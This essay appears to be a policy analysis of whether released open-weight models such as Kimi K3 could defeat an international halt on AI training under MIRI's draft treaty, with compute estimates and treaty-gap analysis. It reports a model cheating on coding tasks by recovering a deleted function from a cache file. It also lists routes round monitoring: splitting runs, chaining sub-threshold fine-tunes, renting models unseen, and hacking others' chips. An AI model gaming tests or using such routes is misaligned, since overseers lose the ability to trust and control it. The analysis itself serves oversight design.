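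The second improvement took harder training tasks as well as more chips, because by then the model was solving most of its existing tasks and had little left to learn from them. Cursor used 25 times as many artificially generated tasks as before and kept making them harder. In one kind of task, an AI agent removed a feature from a working program, and the model had to rebuild it well enough to pass the program's tests. The model sometimes cheated, in one case by recovering a deleted function's details from a leftover cache file, and Cursor needed monitoring software to catch it. A group trying to repeat this with K3 in secret would need a supply of hard tasks and people who could tell whether the model was really solving them.

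A project to improve a released model would not need all its chips in one building. Cursor's reinforcement learning used chips in several regions. The model generated attempts in the United States and Europe while its weights were updated elsewhere. After each step, the training cluster sent out only the changes to the weights, a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. Inspectors looking for a single huge data centre could miss part of such a project.

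### How much computation Cursor used

According to Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, Lee Robinson, who worked at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computation spent on Composer 2 went into the base model, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder reports the figure as a quarter of the *pre-training*, which would leave the amount of additional reinforcement learning unknown.

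If s is the base's share of the total, then:

Cursor's own computation = base computation × (1 − s) ÷ s

The base model's training computation can be estimated from Moonshot's figures. Moonshot trained K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. The usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives 6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³), or about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot then trained K2 further to make K2.5. According to BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5*, a chart from Cursor gives the two stages equal shares of the computation, so together they would come to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI separately estimates 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for K2.5.

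If the base model accounted for a quarter of the total compute, Cursor used three times as much as the base, or about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If Robinson's "about a quarter" meant anything from 20 to 30 percent, Cursor used between 1.4 × 10²⁵ and 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If he counted only the original K2 run as the base, the estimate for Cursor falls to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Even the middle estimate, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, may be too high. At six operations per active parameter per token, it would cover training on more than 90 trillion tokens, six times as many as Moonshot used for K2. Long texts and the generation of attempts account for some of the extra computation, but Cursor may also have been comparing chip-hours rather than FLOP. In that case the true figure would be lower, because chips generating text often run well below their top speed and so perform fewer operations per hour. A range from about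 5 × 10²⁴ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP seems reasonable.

This problem affects the number of chips less, because a chip running slowly is still in use. About 5,800 H100s running at 40 percent of top speed would take three months to perform 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At $3 an hour for each chip, this would cost about $37 million. Cursor needed fewer chips because it used newer ones and number formats that take fewer bits.

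For Composer 2.5, Cursor puts its own share of the training compute at 85 percent. The same calculation gives about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Cursor's part and 4 × 10²⁵ for the whole model. The total is slightly more than Epoch's estimate for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which matched the best closed models in 2024. Cursor did not have to train K2.5 itself, but it still used about as much compute as a leading developer had used two years earlier.

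### Why Cursor trained a larger model

When it announced Composer 2.5, Cursor was already training a "significantly larger" model from scratch with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. It planned to use ten times as much total computation, which would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP if the comparison was with Composer 2.5. In June 2026 its chief executive, Michael Truell, said the new model had 1.5 trillion parameters and had trained on more than 100,000 chips, according to 智东西's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor甩出1.5万亿参数“核弹”* (2026). That is only about 1.5 times as many parameters as K2.5, so most of the planned increase in computation was in the amount of training.

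The obvious explanation is that K2.5 had little room left for improvement. Truell's view partly supports this. 机器之心's *刚被马斯克收购，Cursor掏出新模型* (2026) reports that he thinks scaling up is the only lasting advantage an AI company can have at this stage. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* also reports that the model's prediction error on Cursor's code fell log-linearly during continued pre-training. This means that each doubling of the training reduced the error by the same amount, so each further reduction took twice as much training as the one before.

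But Cursor had other reasons to start again. SpaceX was buying the company for $60 billion and could give it far more chips. Having its own base model would also end Cursor's dependence on a Chinese supplier, which had already caused it some embarrassment. Cursor also wanted a different kind of product. *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes the new model as the first Cursor had built for more than software engineering, with training data that included science and other office work. A general model needs broad knowledge, which K2.5's coding practice would not have supplied.

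Cursor kept the smaller Composer 2.5 on sale and promised more models of that size, although it did not say that they would use a Kimi base. Composer 2.5 scored 11 points higher than Composer 2, which shows that K2.5 could still be improved after the first round of heavy training.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the larger model, Grok 4.5, came out in July and that SpaceXAI said it beat some OpenAI and Anthropic models but not their largest and latest. Later versions kept getting larger. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7 did better than Grok 4.6 on all seven tests in its main comparison, including legal and medical ones. Grok 4.7 had both a larger base and a longer run of reinforcement learning, so it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Cursor's choices suggest that improving a fixed base becomes steadily more expensive, but they don't show that improvement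 stops at some point.

### Whether post-training can skip generations of scale

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accepted that post-training could improve models a great deal, but thought it unlikely to let a model "skip multiple generations" of growth in training computation for the foreseeable future. They noted that some techniques work better on larger models. A developer with a larger base model can use the same techniques and stay ahead.

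If they are right, the owner of K3 could refine it, but not into a model that would otherwise require a hundred times the computation.

R1 is the strongest evidence against their claim. In competition mathematics it skipped at least one generation for about 5 percent of the original cost. It stayed far behind GPT-4.5 in factual recall, however, so the claim held for that part of general ability. They are also right about larger models, because OpenAI could give its own larger models reasoning training too. But the success of a halt depends on how capable a released model becomes in absolute terms, not only on how it compares with an equally refined larger model. If somebody discovered another technique like reasoning training in the third year of a halt, law-abiding companies might be unable to use it while a secret project applied it to K3.

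Composer is weaker evidence against them than its scores suggest. K2.5 had perhaps a tenth of GPT-5's training computation, by Epoch's speculative estimate, and after further training by Cursor it approached even newer closed models in programming. But that training brought Composer 2's total to about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a third of the estimate for GPT-5, and Composer 2.5's to about 60 percent. Cursor still relied on large-scale training, and it paid for most of the computation itself and used it on programming.

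Composer does undermine a different argument in the same paper. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators count only pre-training compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took only about 1 percent as much. The highest figure they knew of was 14 percent, apart from a small robotics model at 200 percent. Cursor's figures were about 300 percent for Composer 2 and 570 percent for Composer 2.5. Some of this was continued pre-training, which a regulator might count, but a rule that counted only Moonshot's original run would miss most of the compute.

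Researchers also disagree about why reinforcement learning helps, and the answer affects how much it can improve a model. One view is that it only makes the model more reliable at solving problems the base model could already solve occasionally. If a model solves a problem once in 200 attempts, reinforcement learning can reward that success until the model gets the problem right almost every time. If the model never solves it, there is no success to reward. Yang Yue and colleagues supported this view in a 2025 paper, finding that base models given enough attempts could solve at least as many problems as their reinforcement-trained versions.

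Cursor tested the same question by giving its model several attempts at each task and counting a success if any attempt worked. Both this best-of-several score and the average score rose with training. If training had only made the model more reliable, the best-of-several score should have stayed about the same. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, takes this to mean that the model was learning new solutions rather than just repeating the ones it knew. The evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one company's coding tasks, and the base model might have caught up if given many more attempts.

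Even if reinforcement learning can extend what a model is able to do, the quality of the base model still matters. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters three different amounts of continued pre-training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The versions that predicted code better before reinforcement learning earned higher rewards after it. Someone who wanted a much better K3 would therefore probably have to do both kinds of training, as Cursor did, and continued pre-training needs a lot of computation.

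Pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about as much compute as 3,000 H100s provide in three months. Adding further training in the proportion Cursor added to K2.5 would take roughly 9,000 H100s for the same period. Adding it in R1's proportion would take only about 150, and better algorithms could reduce both numbers. Governments would have a fair chance of noticing the larger project but could easily miss the smaller one, so a halt may need to limit post-training as well as new models. However, V4-Pro has already had its reasoning training, so a secret project with 150 chips could match R1's improvement only if it found another technique as effective.

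## When a released model would be enough to defeat a halt

A released model might be good enough at AI research to build a better model without a large laboratory, or it might already be so dangerous that its owner wouldn't need a better one. In either case, the copies on people's hard drives would be enough to defeat a halt.

More exactly, a released model defeats a freeze if people can run it on hardware that the halt leaves unmonitored and, by doing so, achieve either of these results:

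- Direct harm: they cause the catastrophe that governments adopted the halt to prevent.
- A successor: they produce a general model more capable than any that existed when the halt began.

Whether a model meets this condition depends partly on the halt's purpose. If governments adopted the halt to prevent superintelligence, using Kimi K3 to break into banks would not defeat it. A slightly better K3 counts as a successor here only if it surpasses the best closed model. The group would also have to train the successor on unmonitored hardware, because inspectors could otherwise stop the training. The most detailed draft treaty would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100-equivalents unmonitored, so the practical question is what a group could do with a released model and a cluster of that size.

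### Why inference is harder to control than training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to prevent superintelligence. It argues that a halt must begin before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference alone. Once such a model exists, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training. The same applies to a model that can do much of AI research, since it might find methods that make up for a shortage of chips.

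Large training runs are fairly easy to recognise because thousands of chips work on one task for weeks and constantly exchange data. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so inspectors could fit a data centre with slow cables that let it serve customers but not train a large model. They could also read the training code before a run starts.

Whether inference is dangerous depends on what the user asks for. The draft would require monitoring of any training run above 10²² FLOP. With that much computation, V4-Pro can produce about 100 million thousand-token answers. An inspector can review one training program, but nobody can read 100 million answers, many of which would contain medical details or trade secrets. Even a careful reader could not always tell what an answer was for. For example, code that speeds up matrix multiplication is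 useful to both a weather forecaster and an AI developer.

AI companies already screen requests for signs of biological weapons work. Scher and colleagues don't know how thorough this screening is, or whether it would become less reliable as models improved. Nobody screens requests to a released model running on private hardware, so their argument for stopping early is stronger for open-weight models than for closed ones.

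In August 2025, they wrote that existing models "don't obviously seem capable enough" to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence, but warned that this could change if governments delayed. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then.

### What open-weight models can do

The evidence on direct harm is mostly about hacking and biology. A joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (July 2026) found K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models. Those stronger models have caused serious incidents but nothing close to a global catastrophe, though their makers can monitor use and cut users off. In biology, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether the answers were accurate, so the test doesn't show whether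 they would help someone make a weapon.

To build a successor, a model would have to work on its own for long periods. The best-known measure of this is the time horizon in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times human experts on software tasks and estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that mid-2025 DeepSeek models were about level with the frontier of late 2024. As of August 2026, the last open-weight model METR had added was Kimi K2 Thinking, in November 2025. METR's tasks also cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so we can learn little about K3 from this measure.

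CAISI's private software test, PortBench, is more recent. A model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. GLM-5.2 passed 41.7 percent of those tests and V4-Pro 43.8 percent, compared with 78.0 for GPT-5.5 and 80.1 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. SemiAnalysis found a much smaller gap on four mostly public tests of long tasks, where K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5, though SemiAnalysis staff still prefer Fable for their own work. PortBench is probably more reliable because its tasks are private.

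Two groups have tested AI research directly, using the same 36 tasks. In *AutoLab*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave each model a working but deliberately poor program and 2 to 12 hours to improve it. Seven of the tasks involve developing AI models, for example by choosing training data or running reinforcement learning. A model scores 0 if it does not improve the program. If it matches an expert's solution, it scores 0.5 on tasks about speed and 1 on tasks with a natural upper limit. On the seven model-development tasks, the closed Opus 4.6 averaged 0.63. The best open-weight model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, averaged 0.47, ahead of the closed Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.36 and GPT-5.4 at 0.35.

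*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tasks in June and July with newer models and different scaffolding. Each model tried every task three times.

| Model | Weights | Average score | Best of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Closed | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 0.65 | 0.75 |

GLM-5.2 therefore performed close to the best closed model in the comparison, and cost $33 a task, compared with $90 for Opus. But the models mostly adapted or combined known techniques. Li and colleagues took each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and judged only three to be new approaches. The tasks didn't require new ideas, though, and human researchers also make progress by combining old ones, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the models couldn't develop a successor.

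The models' difficulty in keeping their gains may matter more. On the model-development tasks, almost all their changes ran correctly, but they preserved improvements and recovered from setbacks less well than on any other kind of task. That would be a serious weakness in a year-long project. Better scaffolding might reduce it. When V4-Pro wrote down lessons from one task and used them on others, its average score rose by 0.09.

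The test closest to building a successor is PostTrainBench, in which an AI agent has a fixed amount of computation to post-train four small base models. According to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench*, the agent chooses its own data and methods and gets no human help. Import AI (2026) reports a record score of 44.7 percent for Locus, the startup Intology's system for turning language models into researchers. Locus beat the human baseline only when it had far more computation, which suggests that good ideas did not fully make up for a lack of chips.

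MIRI's judgement of August 2025 is now doubtful even for open-weight models. GLM-5.2 can do useful AI research, and these tests ended before the release of K3's weights and GLM-5.3. But the tests lasted only hours and started from problems people had already set up, so they don't show that a released model could produce a better general model on sixteen chips. A direct test of that would need to run for months.

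### A research group with sixteen chips

Suppose a small group has sixteen H100s and a released model the size of V4-Pro that reasons as well as a good AI researcher. Twelve of the chips can hold the model, with some memory left for its work. At 40 percent of their top speed, those twelve could in theory generate about 49,000 tokens a second. Chips usually generate text much more slowly, but even a tenth of that rate would support about 120 copies of the model running day and night, each producing 40 tokens a second.

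The group may not need its own chips to run the model. A freeze leaves existing models in service, so the group could rent the same model from a cloud company and keep all sixteen chips for experiments. An inspector who checked only whether the company was training a model would not notice the group's use of it.

These copies could read every published paper, work out the mathematics of a new design, write the code and plan the experiments. But they would have to train models to find out which ideas worked. Scher and colleagues calculate that sixteen H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, assuming a low-precision number format and half the chips' top speed. At that pace, the group could perform about 5 × 10²³ FLOP a year.

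| Work | Time with all sixteen chips |
|---|---|
| Train a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens | 2 hours |
| Train a 30-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens | 11 weeks |
| Repeat the reasoning training that produced R1 | A little over a year |
| Repeat the pre-training of GLM-5 | About 14 years |
| Train a released model as heavily as Cursor trained Kimi K2.5 | 10 to 50 years |

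The GLM-5 estimate uses 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, the figures in *GLM-5 Scales Up*. The R1 estimate comes from the chip time that DeepSeek reported.

The group could run about 4,000 of the smallest experiments a year, enough for a serious research programme. It could compare ways of adjusting weights, for example, or mixtures of training data. But some ideas that improve small models don't improve large ones, and testing each idea on a 30-billion-parameter model would occupy all the group's chips for most of a season. The group could not use small models at all to test other ideas, such as reinforcement learning on hard programming tasks.

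Large laboratories have far more room for such checks. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* recounts its author joking to Moonshot's researchers that an average OpenAI researcher might have a few thousand H100-equivalents. If the figure were 3,000, one person at OpenAI would have almost 190 times as many chips as the whole group.

Building the successor would be the hardest part. The group would need methods about 14 times as efficient just to reproduce GLM-5 in a year, and GLM-5 is already behind the frontier. The group could skip that step by starting from released weights, but it still couldn't train at Cursor's scale. Its best chance would be a new technique that is as effective as R1's and takes as little compute. It could apply such a technique in about a year if small experiments were enough to find it.

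Several things could remove the shortage of computation. Someone might publish or leak a training method that needs much less of it. Many small groups might learn to train one model together over the internet, which is why the MIRI draft would restrict research on such methods. The model might also be good enough at hacking to take over other people's chips, although a large theft would leave evidence for inspectors to find.

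### Whether better software could be enough

Some researchers think better software could make the shortage of chips matter much less. In a software feedback loop, AI finds more efficient methods, which produce better AI, which finds the next improvements faster. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that such a loop, starting with a model called GPT-6, could make AI 100,000 times as efficient. With that gain, a week's work on the group's sixteen chips would be equivalent to about 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, or about 15 times Epoch's rough estimate for training GPT-5.

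Scher and colleagues also expect that much better methods exist, because people learn from far less data than AI models do. But the group would still have to find them with sixteen chips, while a large company in the same feedback loop could run far bigger experiments.

Economists describe the trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A common formula for research output is:

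Research output = [½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Here C is the computing power available for research and L is the amount of thinking, both as fractions of a large laboratory's. The equal weights are only for illustration. Suppose the group's AI copies did as much thinking as the laboratory's staff, but the laboratory had 160,000 chips. Then L is 1 and C is 0.0001.

| σ | Group's research output compared with the laboratory's |
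|---|---|
| 2 | 26 percent |
| 1 | 1 percent |
| Close to 0 | 0.01 percent |

The group could seriously threaten the halt if thinking easily replaces experiments, but it would be almost harmless if the two must grow together. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other, from limited data and got opposite results from two models. In the baseline model, computing power and thinking were strong substitutes. In a version that allowed for experiments growing along with frontier models, σ was about zero, which means the two must grow together.

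More than a year later, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still found the evidence mixed, because it is unclear whether useful experiments have to grow in this way. It also found that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not reached the level needed for an explosion but were probably approaching it. Even so, sixteen chips are probably too few. The estimates describe companies with large numbers of chips, and a formula fitted to those companies may be badly wrong for a group with almost none. The group also has to train the successor after finishing the research. These problems make the group's success doubtful but don't rule it out.

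### How to tell when a model meets the condition

Governments could test for this directly. Any of the following results would be strong evidence that a released model could defeat a halt:

- With its safeguards removed, the model carries out every step of a potentially catastrophic attack in a realistic test, or guides people without training through all of them.
- Working from released weights on sixteen H100s for several months, the model produces a successor that beats the best existing model on private tests in many subjects.
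- The successor repeats the process, and its gains do not shrink much from one round to the next.

The third result would show how far the improvement could go. Suppose the first round adds 4 points on Epoch's general index, and each later round adds a fraction r of the previous round's gain. The total gain approaches 4 ÷ (1 − r). That is 8 points if r is 0.5, about the present gap between open-weight and closed models, and 40 points if r is 0.9, well over the gain from the original GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

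Some earlier signs would be easier to observe. Agents might beat the human baseline on PostTrainBench without extra computation, or methods that they found on small models might keep working in large training runs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much work it does per unit of computation. Evaluators should measure both. If a model does 95 percent of the tasks with little computation, people still have to do the rest, though the sixteen-chip group may include people who can.

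Companies' own thresholds are less direct evidence. According to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), OpenAI's "High" level for self-improvement is equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. A model could reach that level at OpenAI, with plenty of chips for experiments, and still be unable to build a successor on sixteen chips. It would be sensible to give the best closed models the sixteen-chip test before a halt begins. If they fail by a wide margin, weaker released models would very likely fail too.

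If a released model passed, governments would have to control inference or allow far less unmonitored hardware. Controlling inference would require cloud companies to check what their customers were doing with the model and inspectors to monitor small private clusters. Limiting unmonitored hardware to eight H100s would prevent the group from running a model the size of V4-Pro at a useful speed on its own chips, but the group could still run gpt-oss-120b, which fits on one. Scher and colleagues expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be hard to find. They doubt that governments could monitor consumer computers at all, and think it would be wrong to try.

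*We need a hardware moratorium now*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that progress in open models already makes a halt on hardware the only measure that can work. The test results so far don't support that claim, because having only sixteen chips still seems to severely limit anyone trying to build a successor. If a released model removed that limit, governments would have to stop the production of new chips and also take many existing ones out of private hands, since those could keep running for years.

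## What a halt would still have to stop

A freeze that leaves Kimi K3 in use has to keep people from turning it into something much more capable. MIRI's draft agreement tries to do this by limiting further training of older models ten times more strictly than the training of new ones. Scher and colleagues published the draft on November 18, 2025, and believed it would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, keeps the same numbers, although released models had improved a good deal in the meantime.

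### The limits on training

| Computation in the run | Pre-training a new model | Further training of an older model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Needs approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Banned |

Scher and colleagues define any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, whatever the method. Without that definition, Cursor could have called its continued pre-training of Kimi K2.5 a new pre-training run and claimed a limit ten times as high. The rule applies to both open and closed models, so OpenAI could not do another large training run on GPT-5.5 either.

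By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot feasibly stop people from using those weights, but think governments can prevent large modifications, which need far more hardware. One server can run Kimi K2.6, but retraining it as heavily as Cursor retrained K2.5 would take thousands of chips for months.

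Both limits are low by today's standards. DeepSeek used about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train V4-Pro. The draft would allow about a tenth of that for a new model and about 1 percent of it for further training of V4-Pro. Unless training methods improved, new lawful models would be weaker than V4-Pro, so anyone who wanted a better model would start from an existing one. The limit on further training would therefore matter more than the limit on new models.

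DeepSeek's R1 shows roughly how strict that limit is. The reasoning training that turned V3 into R1 added about 5 percent to V3's cost. If it also added 5 percent to the computation, it took about 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than the draft would allow. But this training involves generating text, and chips usually run well below their top speed when they do that, so the true figure may have been under the limit. It might be lawful to apply another equally effective technique to a model of V3's size, if the rules on research allowed anyone to develop one.

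A developer who wanted to use more than 10²² FLOP would first have to report the training code, data and expected computation to a new international technical body. The developer would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and could use only techniques on an approved list. Moonshot, for example, would need the American inspector's approval for a medium-sized fine-tune of its own K3. An earlier version of the treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, had the same limits but treated 30 days of silence as approval. It also gave control to a 15-member council, while the later draft gives the United States and China a veto each.

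Scher and colleagues call all these numbers best guesses. The head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it.

### Finding the chips and watching their use

Inspectors cannot enforce a limit on training unless they know where the chips are. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each government would have to move every group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s into a declared, monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect almost no individuals. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on the same job. A company therefore could not avoid the rule by dividing a cluster among several buildings.

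Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would find the chips through mandatory reports, sales records, inspections and satellite images. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling, which is hard to hide. Smuggled chips are harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

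Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to their installation at a declared site. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. This seems feasible because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines used to print them. China's own chip industry is the main exception, so the plan depends on Chinese cooperation.

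Inspectors at the declared sites would check that the chips were running existing models rather than training. They could use cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, or slow cables between the chips. Because generating attempts is a form of inference, reinforcement learning would be harder to recognise, especially in a project that, like Cursor's, is spread over several sites. Inspectors might have to rerun some of the declared work to tell such a project from ordinary use by customers, which the draft allows.

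The chip rule would also affect people who only want to run released models. K3 needs three ordinary H100 servers (24 chips in total), so anyone running it that way would have to use a monitored site. Kimi K2.6 needs only one server and could still run in a private office.

The draft also restricts research that would make general AI more capable or cheaper to train, and work on better AI chips and on training spread across many small sites. The technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban.

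### What sixteen H100s can do

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 uses an eight-bit number format and averages half its top speed, which comes to about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen of them perform about 1.58 × 10¹⁶. The time to each threshold is then:

- 10²² ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = about 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days
- 10²³ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = about 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) = about 63 million seconds, or two years

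The same calculation for other cluster sizes shows why the authors would start with the largest clusters. The last column gives the date by which they expect governments to have registered all clusters above each size.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 17 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 28 hours | Day 1 |
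| 1,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 73 days | 2 years | Year 2 |

MIRI chose sixteen H100s partly because they would need two years to reach the compute at which new training is banned, which is impractically long. But the threshold for released models is ten times lower, at 10²³ FLOP, and sixteen H100s would reach it in 73 days. In a year they could perform five times the permitted amount, which would be illegal but unmonitored. To make 10²³ FLOP take two years as well, governments would have to lower the limit on unmonitored hardware to 1.6 H100s. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer computers, so the new limit would equal about 5 to 16 of those computers, fewer than many small businesses have.

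A second weakness is the time needed to find small clusters. Under the treaty, every cluster above sixteen chips must be registered within 120 days, but its authors expect the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips to take about two years. A group with 99 H100s that escaped notice for that long could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within the estimated range for Cursor's work on Composer 2, though near the bottom.

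These times assume everything runs well. With a 16-bit format and 40 percent of top speed, each would be two and a half times as long. Memory could be a bigger obstacle. Sixteen H100s cannot hold K3's weights, and updating all of a model's weights normally takes several times as much memory as storing them. The group could train a small set of added weights on a smaller model, or keep most of the data on slower drives and wait longer.

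However, the draft measures chips by speed, not memory. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, has about 15 percent of an H100's speed but 96 gigabytes of memory. A cluster of 107 H20s would fall just under the limit and have more than 10 terabytes of memory, enough to hold seven copies of K3. It would be no faster at training than sixteen H100s, but it could run or modify models too large to fit in those H100s' memory. A final agreement could fix this by adding a limit on total memory.

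### A hobby fine-tune and a Composer-scale run

A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 million tokens of cooking recipes would use about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. That is one part in 20,000 of the amount that would require approval, so the draft would not affect the run. Even K3's owners could train it on about 16 billion tokens without approval.

Stripping a model's safeguards would also usually fall within the range of computing that a halt leaves unrestricted. At $3 per chip-hour, $5,000 pays for at most about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Governments could still forbid the practice under other laws.

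The draft does not say how to count several small runs on the same model. A company with 10,000 H100s could do a thousand runs in a row, each just under 10²² FLOP, and add nearly 10²⁵ FLOP in under two weeks. Inspectors would surely treat that as one run. The right rule is less clear when strangers build on each other's work, as people who share open-weight models often do. If fifty people in turn each downloaded the latest version, trained it for a week and uploaded the result, the model could receive five times the permitted training without anyone exceeding the limit. A final agreement would need to count all the training a model had received since the halt began, though nobody could be sure of the total for a model with an anonymous history.

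A training run on the scale of Composer 2 would clearly be illegal. Cursor probably used between 5 × 10²⁴ and 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50 to 250 times the limit. At the speed the authors assume, the middle estimate of 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 2,300 H100s for three months. Governments should have found a cluster of that size within ten days. To stay below sixteen chips at each site, Cursor would need almost 150 sites, and the draft would still count them as one cluster because they would be working together.

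The draft allows exceptions to its general limits for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Cursor would have trouble getting an exception, because a model that writes better software could also help with AI research.

Cursor could still apply to do a run just under 10²³ FLOP, less than 1 percent of the computation it probably used for Composer 2. If each doubling of computation helped about equally, as it did in Cursor's continued pre-training, the model would lose much less than 99 percent of the improvement, because it would miss only the gains from the last seven or eight doublings. The draft would therefore greatly slow the improvement of released models without stopping it.

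### New scaffolding around an old model

The draft defines a training run as a process that changes a model's weights, so no FLOP limit applies to new scaffolding for K3, however much the scaffolding improves results. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models also excludes techniques that do not change the weights, such as prompting.

The research rules are less clear. The article on restricted research names improvements to *training* methods, which don't include scaffolding. But according to the authors' notes on that article, the ban would also have to cover better algorithms for inference, and the technical body should watch for new prompting methods that make an old model perform much better. The article's list is open-ended, and the technical body could add to it.

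On the most natural reading, ordinary scaffolding would be lawful when the halt began, and the technical body could restrict a particular method if it turned out to be dangerous. By then the code might already be public. A scaffold is usually a small program, even easier to copy than weights, and some have improved models as much as training with ten times the computation would have. Banning all scaffolding would come close to banning new AI products, since almost every company that uses AI writes some.

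The draft gives the technical body the right to test models made under the agreement, which do not include K3. But K3 is public, so the body could still measure the danger by downloading a copy and trying each new scaffold on it. It would have no right to test Mythos or other closed models from before the halt.

### Publishing a closed model after the halt

If Anthropic published the weights of Mythos Preview the day after a halt began, the limits on computation would not apply, because publishing weights involves no training.

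Three other articles come close to covering this case:

- Article I forbids developing or deploying superintelligence, along with activities that materially advance toward it "as described in this Agreement". Mythos is not a superintelligence, and no later article describes the release of weights as such an activity.
- Article VIII forbids publishing or sharing banned research. That could apply to a paper explaining how Anthropic trained Mythos. Applying it to the weights themselves would stretch the meaning of "research", though the technical body could try to redefine the term.
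- Article XIII protects the confidentiality of models that the technical body tests. It covers only models made under the agreement, and it lets their owners give access to others.

The remaining articles cover definitions, chips, inspections, disputes, enforcement, amendments and withdrawal. The draft therefore does not forbid Anthropic from publishing Mythos, although American law might. An appendix recommends that the United States and China develop standards for open weights related to biological and similar weapons, and that AI companies improve their security. These suggestions are for the period before an agreement and would not bind anyone after it.

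The omission is probably an oversight, since the authors worry a great deal about the spread of dangerous AI, and it would be easy to correct. A short article could forbid anyone to publish or transfer the weights of an older model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, unless those weights were already public, and could require the owners to protect the weights against theft. Few companies have such models, and most of them have commercial reasons to keep the weights private anyway.

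### What other proposals would do

Four other proposals would treat released models quite differently.

| Proposal | What it would limit | Effect on released models |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Large training runs, chips and research | People keep using them, but large further training is illegal |
| Moratorium on AI chips | Production and sale of new AI chips for data centres | People can use and retrain them on existing chips |
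| Global compute cap | Making, owning or using models above 10²⁴ FLOP | Most of the large ones become illegal to keep |
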